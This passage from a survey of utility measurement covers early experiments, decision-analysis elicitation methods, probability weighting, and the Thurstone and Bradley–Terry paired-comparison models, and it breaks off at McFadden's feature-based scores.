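| 4.71% | 20 | $1.01 |
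| 0.98% | 101 | $5.07 |

Mosteller and Nogee could draw a utility curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to want better than fair odds, while the guardsmen tended to accept worse. In the second part of the experiment, they used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, in which a player faced two hands at once and won different amounts for beating one or both. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

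Davidson and colleagues found three faults with the design. One was that every bet was a choice between gambling and not gambling, so any pleasure in playing counted as utility of money. A guardsman who liked dice would accept smaller prizes, and the formula would overstate how much he valued them.

The formula also uses the true odds, although people act on the odds they perceive. Mosteller and Nogee acknowledged that if utility is assumed to be proportional to money, the same answers could instead measure perceived probabilities. When utility and perceived probability are both unknown, one equation can't separate them, which is the problem Ramsey had started from.

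Finally, Davidson and colleagues objected that assigning numbers to prizes doesn't establish an interval scale. If four prizes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, an even chance of the best or the worst should be as good as an even chance of the middle two. An experimenter has to check such predictions before comparing distances on the curve. Mosteller and Nogee had tested some predictions, but they did not specify exactly which.

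### A die with no favourite side

Davidson and Suppes, both philosophers at Stanford, and Siegel, a psychologist, tried to do better in the spring of 1954 by turning Ramsey's outline into an experiment. They recruited 19 male students through the university's employment service, which had sent them to do dull jobs such as stapling for $1 an hour. The experimenters offered each student the chance to gamble with two hours' wages instead, and only one person declined. The experimenters had privately promised the employment service that every student would average at least $2 a session, and they could keep that promise by slipping in bets that paid out whatever happened.

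Ramsey's even-chance event was hard to find. Most students in the pilot studies preferred one side of a coin, or odd numbers to even ones on a die. The experimenters therefore used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. When they swapped the prizes for the two syllables, all 19 students were indifferent to within a cent.

The experimenters then looked for amounts of money spaced equally in utility. They set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and the utility of winning 6 cents at +1, and found four more amounts one after another. The next table shows how each indifference fixed the next utility, with the results for the first student. The last column shows the amounts for someone whose utility is proportional to money.

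| Even-chance bets made equally good | New utility | First student | If utility followed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 6¢ or get c; lose 4¢ for certain | u(c) = −3 | −11¢ to −10¢ | −14¢ |
| Get d or c; win 6¢ or lose 4¢ | u(d) = +3 | 11¢ to 12¢ | 16¢ |
| Get d or f; win 6¢ or get c | u(f) = −5 | −18¢ to −15¢ | −24¢ |
| Get g or f; win 6¢ or lose 4¢ | u(g) = +5 | 14¢ to 18¢ | 26¢ |

In the first row, for example, an even chance of 1 and u(c) has to average −1, so u(c) is −3. The amounts are ranges because the students, unlike Mosteller and Nogee's respondents, almost never changed their minds about an offer. The experimenters could not look for a bet that a student accepted half the time, so they looked for the cent at which he switched from one bet to the other. The ranges widen down the table because each amount depends on the ones before it.

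The experimenters then ran the checks that Mosteller and Nogee had left out. If the utilities are right, an even chance of 6¢ or f should be as good as an even chance of −4¢ or c, because the utilities in each bet have the same sum (1 − 5 = −1 − 3). The experimenters used this second pair of bets to find a new range for c, which had to contain the old one. Fifteen of the 19 students passed this check and three others like it. Of the four who failed, two had not really wanted to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

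The count of 15 out of 19 is slightly generous. The first step compares a gamble with a certain loss, so a taste for gambling could still distort it. For about a third of the students, the first check failed and the experimenters moved c by a cent and tried again. Still, the curves were fairly stable. Of the eight students who repeated the procedure between a few days and several weeks later, seven gave substantially the same results, and three of those seven gave exactly the same results.

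Only three of the 15 curves were consistent with utility proportional to money. According to Moscati, ten had the same shape as the first student's curve, showing some willingness to take risks over gains and caution over losses.

Davidson and colleagues could now measure felt probabilities separately from utilities. They made a die that could land on only four sides and tested seven students on the chance of one particular side coming up. Five gave consistent answers, and four of those five acted as if the chance was lower than its true value of one quarter. The average for the five was about 0.21. Mosteller and Nogee's formula gives a prize won one time in four a utility of 3, but if the player feels that chance is 0.21, the utility should be about 3.8. The sample was very small, as Davidson and colleagues admitted, but an error of that size would noticeably change the shape of a utility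 curve.

Their method works only where the experimenter can adjust the outcomes in tiny steps, as with money. In 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried to measure seven music students' utilities for classical records. So many of the choices formed cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, that even ranking the records was difficult, probably because the students found the records too similar. Most state–action pairs can't be adjusted in tiny steps either.

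### Fixed outcomes and stated prices

Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, later offered eight sailors even-chance bets on seven amounts, chosen in advance, between a loss of 39 cents and a gain of 42 cents. Each choice implies that one gap in utility is at least as large as another. A sailor's choices usually contradicted one another, so Suppes and Walsh looked for the smallest factor by which they had to stretch the larger gaps to make all his choices fit. One sailor was perfectly consistent, which gave a factor of 1, while three sailors' choices required a factor of 1.9.

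Suppes and Walsh then used the fitted utilities to predict 560 later choices. They got 306 right and 222 wrong, and the other 32 were ties, which gave no prediction. Predictions based on money alone were right 257 times and wrong 191 times, with 112 ties. Most of the difference comes from the number of ties. Excluding them, the utility predictions were right 58% of the time and the money predictions 57%. The utility predictions did better when Suppes and Walsh counted only the cases where one gap exceeded the other by more than the sailor's own factor. They were then right 128 times and wrong 53 times, but the other 379 choices had no clear prediction.

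All these methods needed many choices to locate each point on the utility curve. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, replaced the repeated choices with a stated price. They asked two Yale students for the lowest price they would accept for each of a series of wagers paying between nothing and $1. Their experiment introduced the use of a random offer to discourage sellers from exaggerating that price.

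A selling price gives an indifference point in one answer. If a student would sell an even chance of $1 or nothing for 40 cents, then 40 cents has a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the dollar. The students' prices fitted expected utility better as the students got used to the task. But Becker and colleagues, like Mosteller and Nogee, assumed that their respondents weighted outcomes by the stated probabilities. Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals later gave another reason to doubt stated prices.

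### From confidence to scepticism

According to *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati, 2017), researchers in the 1950s were confident in both expected utility theory and the utility values obtained with it, but scepticism about both grew from the mid-1970s.

Friedman and Savage said in 1952 that Mosteller and Nogee's results justified "mild optimism", but critics such as Allais considered them inconclusive or too far removed from real decisions. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called the Stanford experiment the most elegant in the field, but doubted that its measurements would apply outside the laboratory. Suppes himself said in 1961 that the experiments were too fragile to support the large claims people made for utility theory. He expected researchers in government and industry to start measuring utilities for important decisions soon,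 but they didn't, and economists lost interest in experiments to measure utility during the 1960s. Moscati suggests that economists saw no urgent need to find out where expected utility failed, because the existing results made it look like an acceptable predictor of choice.

A group of psychologists at the University of Michigan, including Lichtenstein, Slovic and Amos Tversky, looked for choices that violated expected utility theory, which they could do without measuring anyone's utility. In 1979 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published prospect theory, a rival account of choice under risk, and cited both Mosteller and Nogee and the Stanford experiment. They made people's distortion of probabilities part of the explanation of how people choose, whereas Davidson and colleagues had tried to design their experiment to avoid it.

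Lenfant names three studies that compared methods of measuring utility, by Karmarkar in 1974, McCord and de Neufville in 1983, and Hershey and Schoemaker in 1985. All three found that different methods produce different utilities. Hershey and Schoemaker compared asking for the sure amount that is as good as a given gamble with asking for the winning probability that makes a gamble as good as a given sure amount. The two questions give the same utility curve for someone who maximises expected utility, but in their results the probability question made people look more risk-averse. Mosteller and Nogee had varied the prize because they thought people understood money better, and this choice turned out to affect the utilities they measured.

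## How do choices between gambles yield a utility function?

By the early 1980s, decision analysts had about two dozen ways to turn choices between gambles into a utility function. Farquhar reviewed them in *State of the Art—Utility Assessment Methods* (1984), including about half that were previously unpublished. They all belong to the third of the survey's five steps, in which the decision maker compares gambles.

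Farquhar divides the methods into standard-gamble methods, which compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and paired-gamble methods, which compare two gambles. In both, the analyst fixes everything in the comparison except one item, which the respondent supplies. The table shows the four kinds of standard-gamble question.

| Method | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Would you rather have $400, or an even chance of $1,000 or nothing? | A choice |
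| Probability equivalence | What chance of $1,000, and otherwise nothing, is as good as $400? | A probability |
| Certainty equivalence | What sure amount is as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing? | A sure outcome |
| Value equivalence | What prize makes an even chance of that prize or nothing as good as $400? | A prize |

Mosteller and Nogee used value equivalence when they varied the prize in their dice game.

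### Closing in on an indifference point

Suppose an analyst wants the utility of the farmer's millet harvest in a wet year, on a scale where the best harvest has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of the millet is the probability p at which she finds it as good as a gamble that gives the best harvest with probability p and the worst otherwise. She may find it hard to name this probability, but the analyst can approximate it by asking her to make a few choices between the millet and gambles with different values of p.

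| Chance of the best harvest in the gamble | Farmer's choice | Utility of the millet lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Millet | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Millet | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | Gamble | 0.75 and 0.875 |

Each question uses the midpoint of the remaining interval, so each answer halves the interval. Three answers leave a width of 0.125, and seven would leave less than 0.01. The procedure assumes she makes no mistakes, because one wrong answer permanently rules out the true value.

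Other choices narrow down the utilities too. Let a be the utility of millet in a wet year and b its utility in a dry year. If the farmer prefers an even chance of the two millet harvests to a 0.7 chance of the best harvest and otherwise the worst, then:

0.5a + 0.5b > 0.7

This constraint is linear because it only multiplies the unknown utilities by known probabilities and adds the results. Every choice between gambles gives such a constraint, so analysts can use linear programming to work out which utilities remain possible. This standard technique finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints.

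The farmer's four choices are enough to settle the decision, although neither of millet's two utilities is known exactly. Her choices show that a is above 0.75 and a + b is above 1.4. The expected utility of planting millet is 0.6a + 0.4b, which equals 0.4(a + b) + 0.2a and so must be above 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. Rice has an expected utility of 0.60, so she should plant millet.

### Midpoint chaining

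When outcomes vary continuously, as money does, the analyst can ask for certainty equivalents instead. In midpoint chaining, every gamble is an even chance of two outcomes whose utilities the analyst already knows, so the answer has a utility halfway between them. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, and a respondent gives these answers:

| Even chance of | Equally good sure amount | Its utility |
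|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or $0 | $400 | 1/2 |
| $400 or $0 | $180 | 1/4 |
| $1,000 or $400 | $660 | 3/4 |

A fourth question checks the others. An even chance of $180 or $660 has an expected utility of (1/4 + 3/4)/2 = 1/2, so the respondent should find it as good as $400. If she names a different amount, at least one of her answers needs revising.

The method is popular because the arithmetic is simple and the analyst can stop after any question. However, each answer is used in later questions (chaining), so an error in the first one distorts the rest of the curve. Farquhar thought the profession relied too heavily on chaining and wrote the survey partly to promote alternatives.

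### Fitting a family of functions

Knowing a person's general attitude to risk can reduce the number of questions. The even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth $500 on average, but the respondent would settle for $400. The difference of $100 is her risk premium. If adding the same amount to both prizes never changes the premium, her utility function must be either a straight line or an exponential. For someone who dislikes risk, the exponential has this form:

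u(x) = a − b × e^(−rx)

The constants a and b only set the zero and the unit, so we only need to find r, which measures her caution. Her answer of $400 is enough to estimate r at about 0.00082 per dollar. The function then predicts answers of $184 and $663 for utilities of 1/4 and 3/4, close to the $180 and $660 she gave.

The analyst should still check that the family suits her. If she has a constant risk premium, an even chance of $2,000 or $1,000 should be worth $1,400 to her. People who become less risk-averse as the amounts rise will name a higher figure. Farquhar describes an analysis of investment decisions in which Spetzler started with a logarithmic function, which allows for such a decline in risk aversion, but had to add two parameters to make it fit well.

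### Adjacent gambles

Gambles over the best and worst outcomes can be hard to imagine when those outcomes are extreme. The adjacent gambles method compares each outcome only with its neighbours in the ranking. The farmer would say what chance of wet-year millet, against the failed rice crop, is as good as dry-year millet. She would then say what chance of the best harvest, against dry-year millet, is as good as wet-year millet. Suppose she answers 0.875 and 1/3. Her answers give two equations:

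b = 0.875a

a = 1/3 + (2/3)b

Solving them gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.7. According to Novick and Lindley, who developed the method, small errors in the stated probabilities have relatively little effect on the utilities as long as the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1.

Novick and Lindley also recommended asking more questions than the equations require. Suppose the farmer later says that wet-year millet is as good as a gamble with a 0.75 chance of the best harvest and a 0.25 chance of the worst, which implies a = 0.75. No pair of utilities now satisfies all three equations. The analyst can choose the utilities that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of each equation, instead of asking her to revise an answer. This least-squares fit gives a = 0.76 and b = 0.65. It smooths out inconsistencies, but it can't remove an error that affects all her answers in the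 same direction.

### The certainty effect

Standard gambles are prone to such an error, because people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Farquhar reports an experiment of Tversky's in which many people preferred $45 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The same people preferred a 1/20 chance of $100 to a 1/10 chance of $45. If u($0) = 0, their first preference implies that:

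u($45) > ½ × u($100)

Their other preference implies that 1/20 × u($100) > 1/10 × u($45), and multiplying both sides by 10 gives:

u($45) < ½ × u($100)

No utility function fits both choices. Dividing both chances of winning in one choice by ten produces the other, which should make no difference to someone who maximises expected utility. Most respondents were mildly embarrassed when they learned of the contradiction, but very few wanted to change their choices.

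Prospect theory explains such choices by replacing probabilities with decision weights, as Prelec recounts in *The Probability Weighting Function*. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w(p) that a person gives to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. With that value, chances of 0.05 and 0.1 get weights of 0.132 and 0.186, which are too high, and a chance of 0.5 gets 0.421, which is too low. A certain outcome has a weight of 1. These weights produce both choices in Tversky's experiment even if utility is proportional to money. The sure $45 is worth more than the even chance of $100, which is worth 0.421 × 100 = 42.1. The 1/20 chance of $100 is worth 13.2, compared with 8.4 for the 1/10 chance of $45.

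Distortions of this size could change which crop the farmer plants. Suppose her utilities for millet are really 0.6 and 0.5, so she should plant rice. If she weights probabilities according to the formula, she will find the two millet harvests as good as gambles with chances of about 0.79 and 0.65. An analyst who takes these as her utilities will calculate 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.73 for millet and wrongly recommend it over rice.

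That conclusion treats probability weighting as a distortion rather than as part of what the farmer wants. Wakker and Deneffe defend this position in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996). They accept expected utility as the standard for making decisions but argue that eliciting utilities is a descriptive task, so analysts have to allow for people's departures from that standard.

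### Certainty and probability answers compared

Probability weighting does not explain every inconsistency. Someone who says that $400 is as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing should answer "one half" if later asked what chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, is as good as $400. This holds even if she distorts probabilities, since both questions involve the same gamble and therefore the same weight. Hershey and Schoemaker asked linked questions of this kind in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments.

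Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) illustrate the size of the gap in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*. They questioned 65 economics students in Murcia about two states of poor health, in sessions at least a week apart. In the first session, each student considered a gamble between living a given number of years in full health and dying immediately. The student named the chance of full health that made the gamble as good as living the same number of years in poor health for certain. In the next session, the experimenters offered the gamble with that chance and asked how many years in poor health would be as good. A consistent student would name the original number of years. For the milder condition, the median answers were 17 years instead of 13, 27 instead of 24, and 42 instead of 38.

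Hershey and Schoemaker attribute the difference to a shift in the respondent's reference point. When the probability question fixes $400 as the sure option, she starts to think of it as hers, so the gamble looks like a chance to gain $600 or lose $400. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, by a factor of about 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. If her utility is proportional to money and she does not distort probabilities, she will be indifferent when p × 600 = 2.25 × (1 − p) × 400, which gives p = 0.6 rather than the 0.4 that expected utility implies. The certainty question leaves the sure amount open, so she has no fixed sum to compare the gamble with.

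Another possible cause, Wakker and Deneffe suggest, is that people who answer with a probability pay more attention to probabilities and so become more aware of the risk. Both explanations predict that probability questions will make people look too cautious.

The situation the analyst describes also affects people's choices. Farquhar distinguishes selling a gamble, buying one, choosing a gamble or money as a gift, and choosing which of the two to give up. In a sale or purchase, one option is to leave things as they are, and many people favour it for that reason alone. Choosing a gift avoids this because either option changes the person's position.

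### Lottery equivalents

In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville proposed asking people to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a certain outcome. They criticised standard methods because the resulting utilities depend on which probabilities the analyst uses, chaining carries errors from earlier answers into later ones, and the range and reference point keep changing.

In their method, both options are gambles with the same worst outcome. The farmer might compare an even chance of wet-year millet with a chance p of the best harvest, where she gets the worst harvest if she loses either gamble. If a is the utility of wet-year millet, she is indifferent when 0.5 × a = p × 1, so a = p/0.5. If she is indifferent at p = 0.3, wet-year millet has a utility of 0.6. The analyst can ask about each outcome separately, so no question depends on an earlier answer.

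Lottery equivalents deal with the special appeal of certainty, but the calculation still relies on stated probabilities. If the farmer's real utility is 0.6 and she follows the weighting formula with γ = 0.61, she will answer about 0.19 rather than 0.3, because she overweights small chances. The analyst will then calculate a utility of 0.37. The standard gamble gave 0.79 for the same farmer, so under this formula lottery equivalents replace a large overestimate with a large underestimate. How well they work therefore depends on how much people distort small probabilities.

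Comparing two gambles is also harder. Farquhar quotes Novick and colleagues, who tried another paired-gamble method and reported that even experienced respondents found it difficult and became tired and bored.

### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe removed probabilities from the calculation altogether. In their tradeoff method, the respondent faces an uncertain event E, such as a candidate winning an election. The analyst chooses two reference outcomes, r and a better one R, for the case where E does not happen, and a starting outcome x₀ for the case where it does. The respondent then names the outcome x₁ that makes these two gambles equally good:

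- x₁ if E happens, and r if it doesn't
- x₀ if E happens, and R if it doesn't

If p is the probability of E, indifference means that:

p × u(x₁) + (1 − p) × u(r) = p × u(x₀) + (1 − p) × u(R)

Rearranging gives:

p × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

The analyst now puts x₁ in place of x₀, keeps everything else the same, and asks for a new outcome x₂. The same steps give:

p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

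The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal and p cancels:

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

Repeating the question produces a series of outcomes spaced equally in utility. Nobody needs to know the probability p, as long as it is above zero. If the respondent replaces p with a distorted weight, that weight also cancels, provided it stays the same across questions. Ramsey's method also found equal differences in utility, but it needed an event that the respondent believed had a probability of exactly one half.

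In the newer versions of prospect theory, the weights can also depend on which outcome is better. The analyst can keep the weights constant by choosing reference outcomes that are both worse, or both better, than every outcome in the series, and by not mixing gains with losses.

Wakker and Deneffe first tested the method on 54 students and medical residents. They asked each person to imagine having symptoms of one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. The usual operation gave 5 more years of life if the person had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. The new one gave only 2 years for disease 1, and respondents said how many years for disease 2 would make it as good as the usual operation. The average answer was 11.3 years. Each person's answer then replaced the 6 years in the next question, and the next three answers averaged 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Wakker and Deneffe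 gave only a vague indication of how likely each disease was, to make the test difficult.

They then asked certainty and probability questions about gambles between 6 years and each person's own final answer. If people maximised expected utility, the two columns of years in the next table would match, and the probabilities would equal the utilities on the left. The probability answers come from the 20 people available for those questions.

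| Utility according to the tradeoff method | Tradeoff answer | Certainty equivalent | Probability equivalent of the tradeoff answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 0.875 |

The utility of 11.3 years is about 0.3 according to the certainty equivalents, but above 0.5 according to the probability question. A second experiment, about investments whose returns depended on an election, found smaller differences. The probability answers averaged 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the tradeoff answers.

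The tradeoff curves for years of life and for money had a similar shape. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that people seemed more cautious about their lives mainly because certainty and probability questions distort answers more when life is at stake. An analyst using only the older methods would have attributed this caution to utility. The main argument for the tradeoff method is its derivation, since the experiments can't confirm that the utilities it produces are correct. There is no independent measure to compare them with, and the tradeoff questions always came first.

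A drawback of the method is that errors accumulate, because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error after n answers is typically √n times the error after one, so the ninth outcome is about three times as uncertain as the first. The analyst can reduce the error by repeating the series with different reference outcomes. The questions are also hard to answer. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude nine of their 54 participants because they could not answer, left questions blank or preferred fewer years to more. They excluded another four because, at some point, no number of extra years would compensate them.

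Like the Stanford experiment, the tradeoff method works only with adjustable outcomes. The farmer would have to answer in sacks of grain, and the analyst would have to assume that size is the only thing about a harvest that matters to her. Probability equivalence and lottery equivalents keep the outcomes fixed and adjust the probabilities, so they are easier to apply to state–action pairs.

### Later tests of the remedies

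In *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes also found substantially higher utilities with standard gambles, which include a certain option, than with comparisons of two risky options.

The Murcia experiment included two such comparisons. Both began with a gamble that gave the student a 0.35 chance of living a given number of years in poor health and a 0.65 chance of death. In one, students stated what chance of living the same number of years in full health would be equally good. In the other, the chance stayed at 0.35 and students stated how many years in full health would be equally good. The table gives the utilities for the milder condition, calculated from the median answers by assuming that utility is proportional to years of life.

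| Method | 13 years | 24 years | 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Probability equivalence | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Certainty equivalence | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Two gambles, answered with a probability | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two gambles, answered in years | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Under expected utility, every number in a column should be the same. The two methods without a certain option agreed closely, and Bleichrodt and colleagues found no significant difference between them. This suggests that the students overweighted small chances less than the 1992 formula implies, which favors lottery equivalents. However, when Bleichrodt and colleagues replaced the straight line for the value of extra years with the curve that best fitted expected utility, the two methods differed significantly.

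Another remedy is to ask the standard questions and correct the answers afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, used published estimates to adjust for probability weighting and loss aversion, and the gap between certainty and probability answers disappeared in their experiment. The same estimates helped much less with the Murcia data. Of ten comparisons between pairs of methods, four to seven still showed significant differences, depending on the health state and the number of years, compared with six to nine without correction. Fitting the correction to the students' own answers reduced this to between one and four. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because Bleichrodt and colleagues chose the parameters to make the methods agree.

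McCord and de Neufville had complained that utilities depended on the probability in the question. Abdellaoui (2008) found no such dependence when measuring utility under prospect theory instead of expected utility, which supports correcting for the distortions. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, disagreed about the cause. In their experiment, expected utility did well when no option was close to certain but failed near certainty for about 40% of people. Prospect theory's weighting did not fit the results either. If they are right, lottery equivalents may need no correction as long as the analyst avoids probabilities close to 1. This dispute matters less for the tradeoff method, which is valid under both expected utility and prospect theory. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, have since extended the method to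 measure loss aversion, again without assuming a particular shape for the utility function.

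## How are inconsistent choices turned into scores?

People often answer the same question differently on different days. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people are about 75–85% consistent in choices between gambles. A method that halves an interval after every answer cannot account for this inconsistency. Statistical models of choice use it to estimate how much more a person values one item than another. If a farmer prefers one harvest to another nine times out of ten, the difference in their value to her is probably larger than for a pair she is split on. These models give each item a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often she picks one item over the other.

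### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone published the first such model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927, before his experiment with hats and shoes. He imagined an observer comparing things like handwriting specimens in pairs. Each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. The impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a central value S, which is the specimen's score. Their standard deviation σ is larger for ambiguous specimens. On each occasion, the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression.

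The difference between the two impressions also follows a normal distribution, so the proportion of choices reveals how far apart the scores are:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the proportion of choices for item 1, converted into standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. The term r is the correlation between the two impressions. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both items, which makes r positive. A fine item can also make the other look worse by contrast, which makes r negative.

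In this form the equation has too many unknowns to solve, since every new pair brings its own correlation. Even if r is the same for all pairs, the analyst needs at least five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore described simpler cases. The simplest, Case V, assumes that every σ is equal and r is zero. With σ as the unit of measurement, S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂, or equivalently:

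P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of items that makes impressions normally distributed; he did not claim to have discovered that they are. The definition can still fail a test, because the distances obtained from different pairs have to agree with one another.

The law applies most naturally to one observer who judges each pair many times. Pooling a group's answers also requires assuming that opinions across the group are normally distributed, and Thurstone warned against this when prejudices split the group. If half a village always chooses rice and the other half always chooses millet, the two crops get equal scores although nobody is indifferent between them. Thurstone nevertheless applied the law to social preferences in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* in 1928, and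 called this "a rather severe test".

### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a similar model to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and it usually carries their names. Each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is:

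P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The score sᵢ is the natural logarithm of the item's strength, πᵢ. If one item is four times as strong as another, the odds that it wins a comparison between them are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two items' scores.

Suppose a farmer compares each pair of three harvests ten times. She chooses A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times, and A over C 9 times. If one scale describes her choices, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

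| | Log-odds (Bradley–Terry) | Distance (Thurstone, Case V) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| B over C, 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sum of the two | 2.23 | 1.93 |
| A over C, 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.81 |

The sums are close to the observed distances under both models. From the first two rows, Bradley–Terry predicts that she will choose A over C 90.3% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91.4%. Ten trials are too few to distinguish either figure from 90%. The two models are generally so similar that choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

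Her inconsistency will sometimes produce a cycle even though the scores have a clear order. In a round of three questions, the chance that she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056. The opposite cycle has a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054. About one round in nine will therefore contain a cycle, so a single cycle is poor evidence that she has no stable preferences.

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the model a justification in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. His choice axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Suppose the farmer chooses harvests A, B and C with nonzero probabilities p, q and r when all three are available. The odds of A over B must still be p to q when only those two are available, so she chooses A with probability p/(p + q), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with p and q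 as the strengths.

The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from a model like Thurstone's, in which a person adds a random error to each option's score and chooses the option with the larger total. The choice probabilities match the formula exactly if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has a longer tail on one side.

### Fitting the scores

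With real data the distances never add up exactly, so the analyst looks for the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times the respondent chose i over j, the likelihood of all the answers is:

L = Π [πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]^wᵢⱼ, multiplied over every ordered pair i, j

At the maximum, the model's expected number of wins for each item equals the number it actually won. Writing Wᵢ for item i's total wins and nᵢⱼ for the number of comparisons between i and j, this condition becomes:

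πᵢ = Wᵢ / Σ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)], summed over every other item j

The strengths appear on both sides of the equations, so Zermelo solved for them iteratively. The analyst starts with any positive strengths, puts them into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats until they stop changing. In the farmer's case, A has 17 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. The table shows the strengths relative to C's.

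| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.15 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.15 | 2.38 | 1 |
| Final values | 9.17 | 2.32 | 1 |

The final scores are 2.22 for A, 0.84 for B and 0 for C. They imply that A is chosen over B 79.8% of the time, B over C 69.8% and A over C 90.2%, close to the observed 80%, 70% and 90%. The scores are much less certain than this close fit suggests. With thirty answers, the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 0.75, so a wide range of gaps is plausible.

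Each round of Zermelo's algorithm raises the likelihood, but progress can be slow. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) rearranged the equations to reach the same answer faster. In this example, one round of Newman's version puts A at 7.5 times C's strength, and Zermelo's algorithm needs four rounds to exceed that ratio.

Some sets of answers have no unique finite solution. If A wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. If the respondent never compares one group of items with another, the data don't determine the distance between the groups' scores. A unique finite fit exists only when the comparisons are strongly connected, as *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) explains. Comparisons are strongly connected if, however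 the analyst divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

Under this condition, the model can't produce finite scores for a farmer who always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, even though her answers are perfectly clear. The model estimates the distances between scores from how often people contradict themselves, so perfectly consistent answers give only a ranking. This would have been a problem with the Stanford students, who almost never changed their minds about an offer.

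The usual remedy is to add a penalty for extreme scores, or a prior distribution that makes them improbable. One common prior has the same effect as giving every item one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent of strength 1. This connects all the items and ensures that none has a perfect record. If A has beaten B in all ten of their comparisons, the gap between their scores is 2.76 instead of infinite, and the model gives A a 94% chance of winning the next one. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) similarly adds a small quantity to the recorded results. The scores depend on the analyst's assumptions, because a weaker prior would give A a larger lead over B and the answers alone don't determine which lead is right.

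*Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) changes the model differently, by allowing ties in the ranking. This suits sparse data, where a small difference between two scores may be only noise.

### Scores that depend on features

So far every item has had its own score, which says nothing about items that nobody has compared. The economist Daniel McFadden addressed this in the 1970s by calculating the score from the item's features:

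V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

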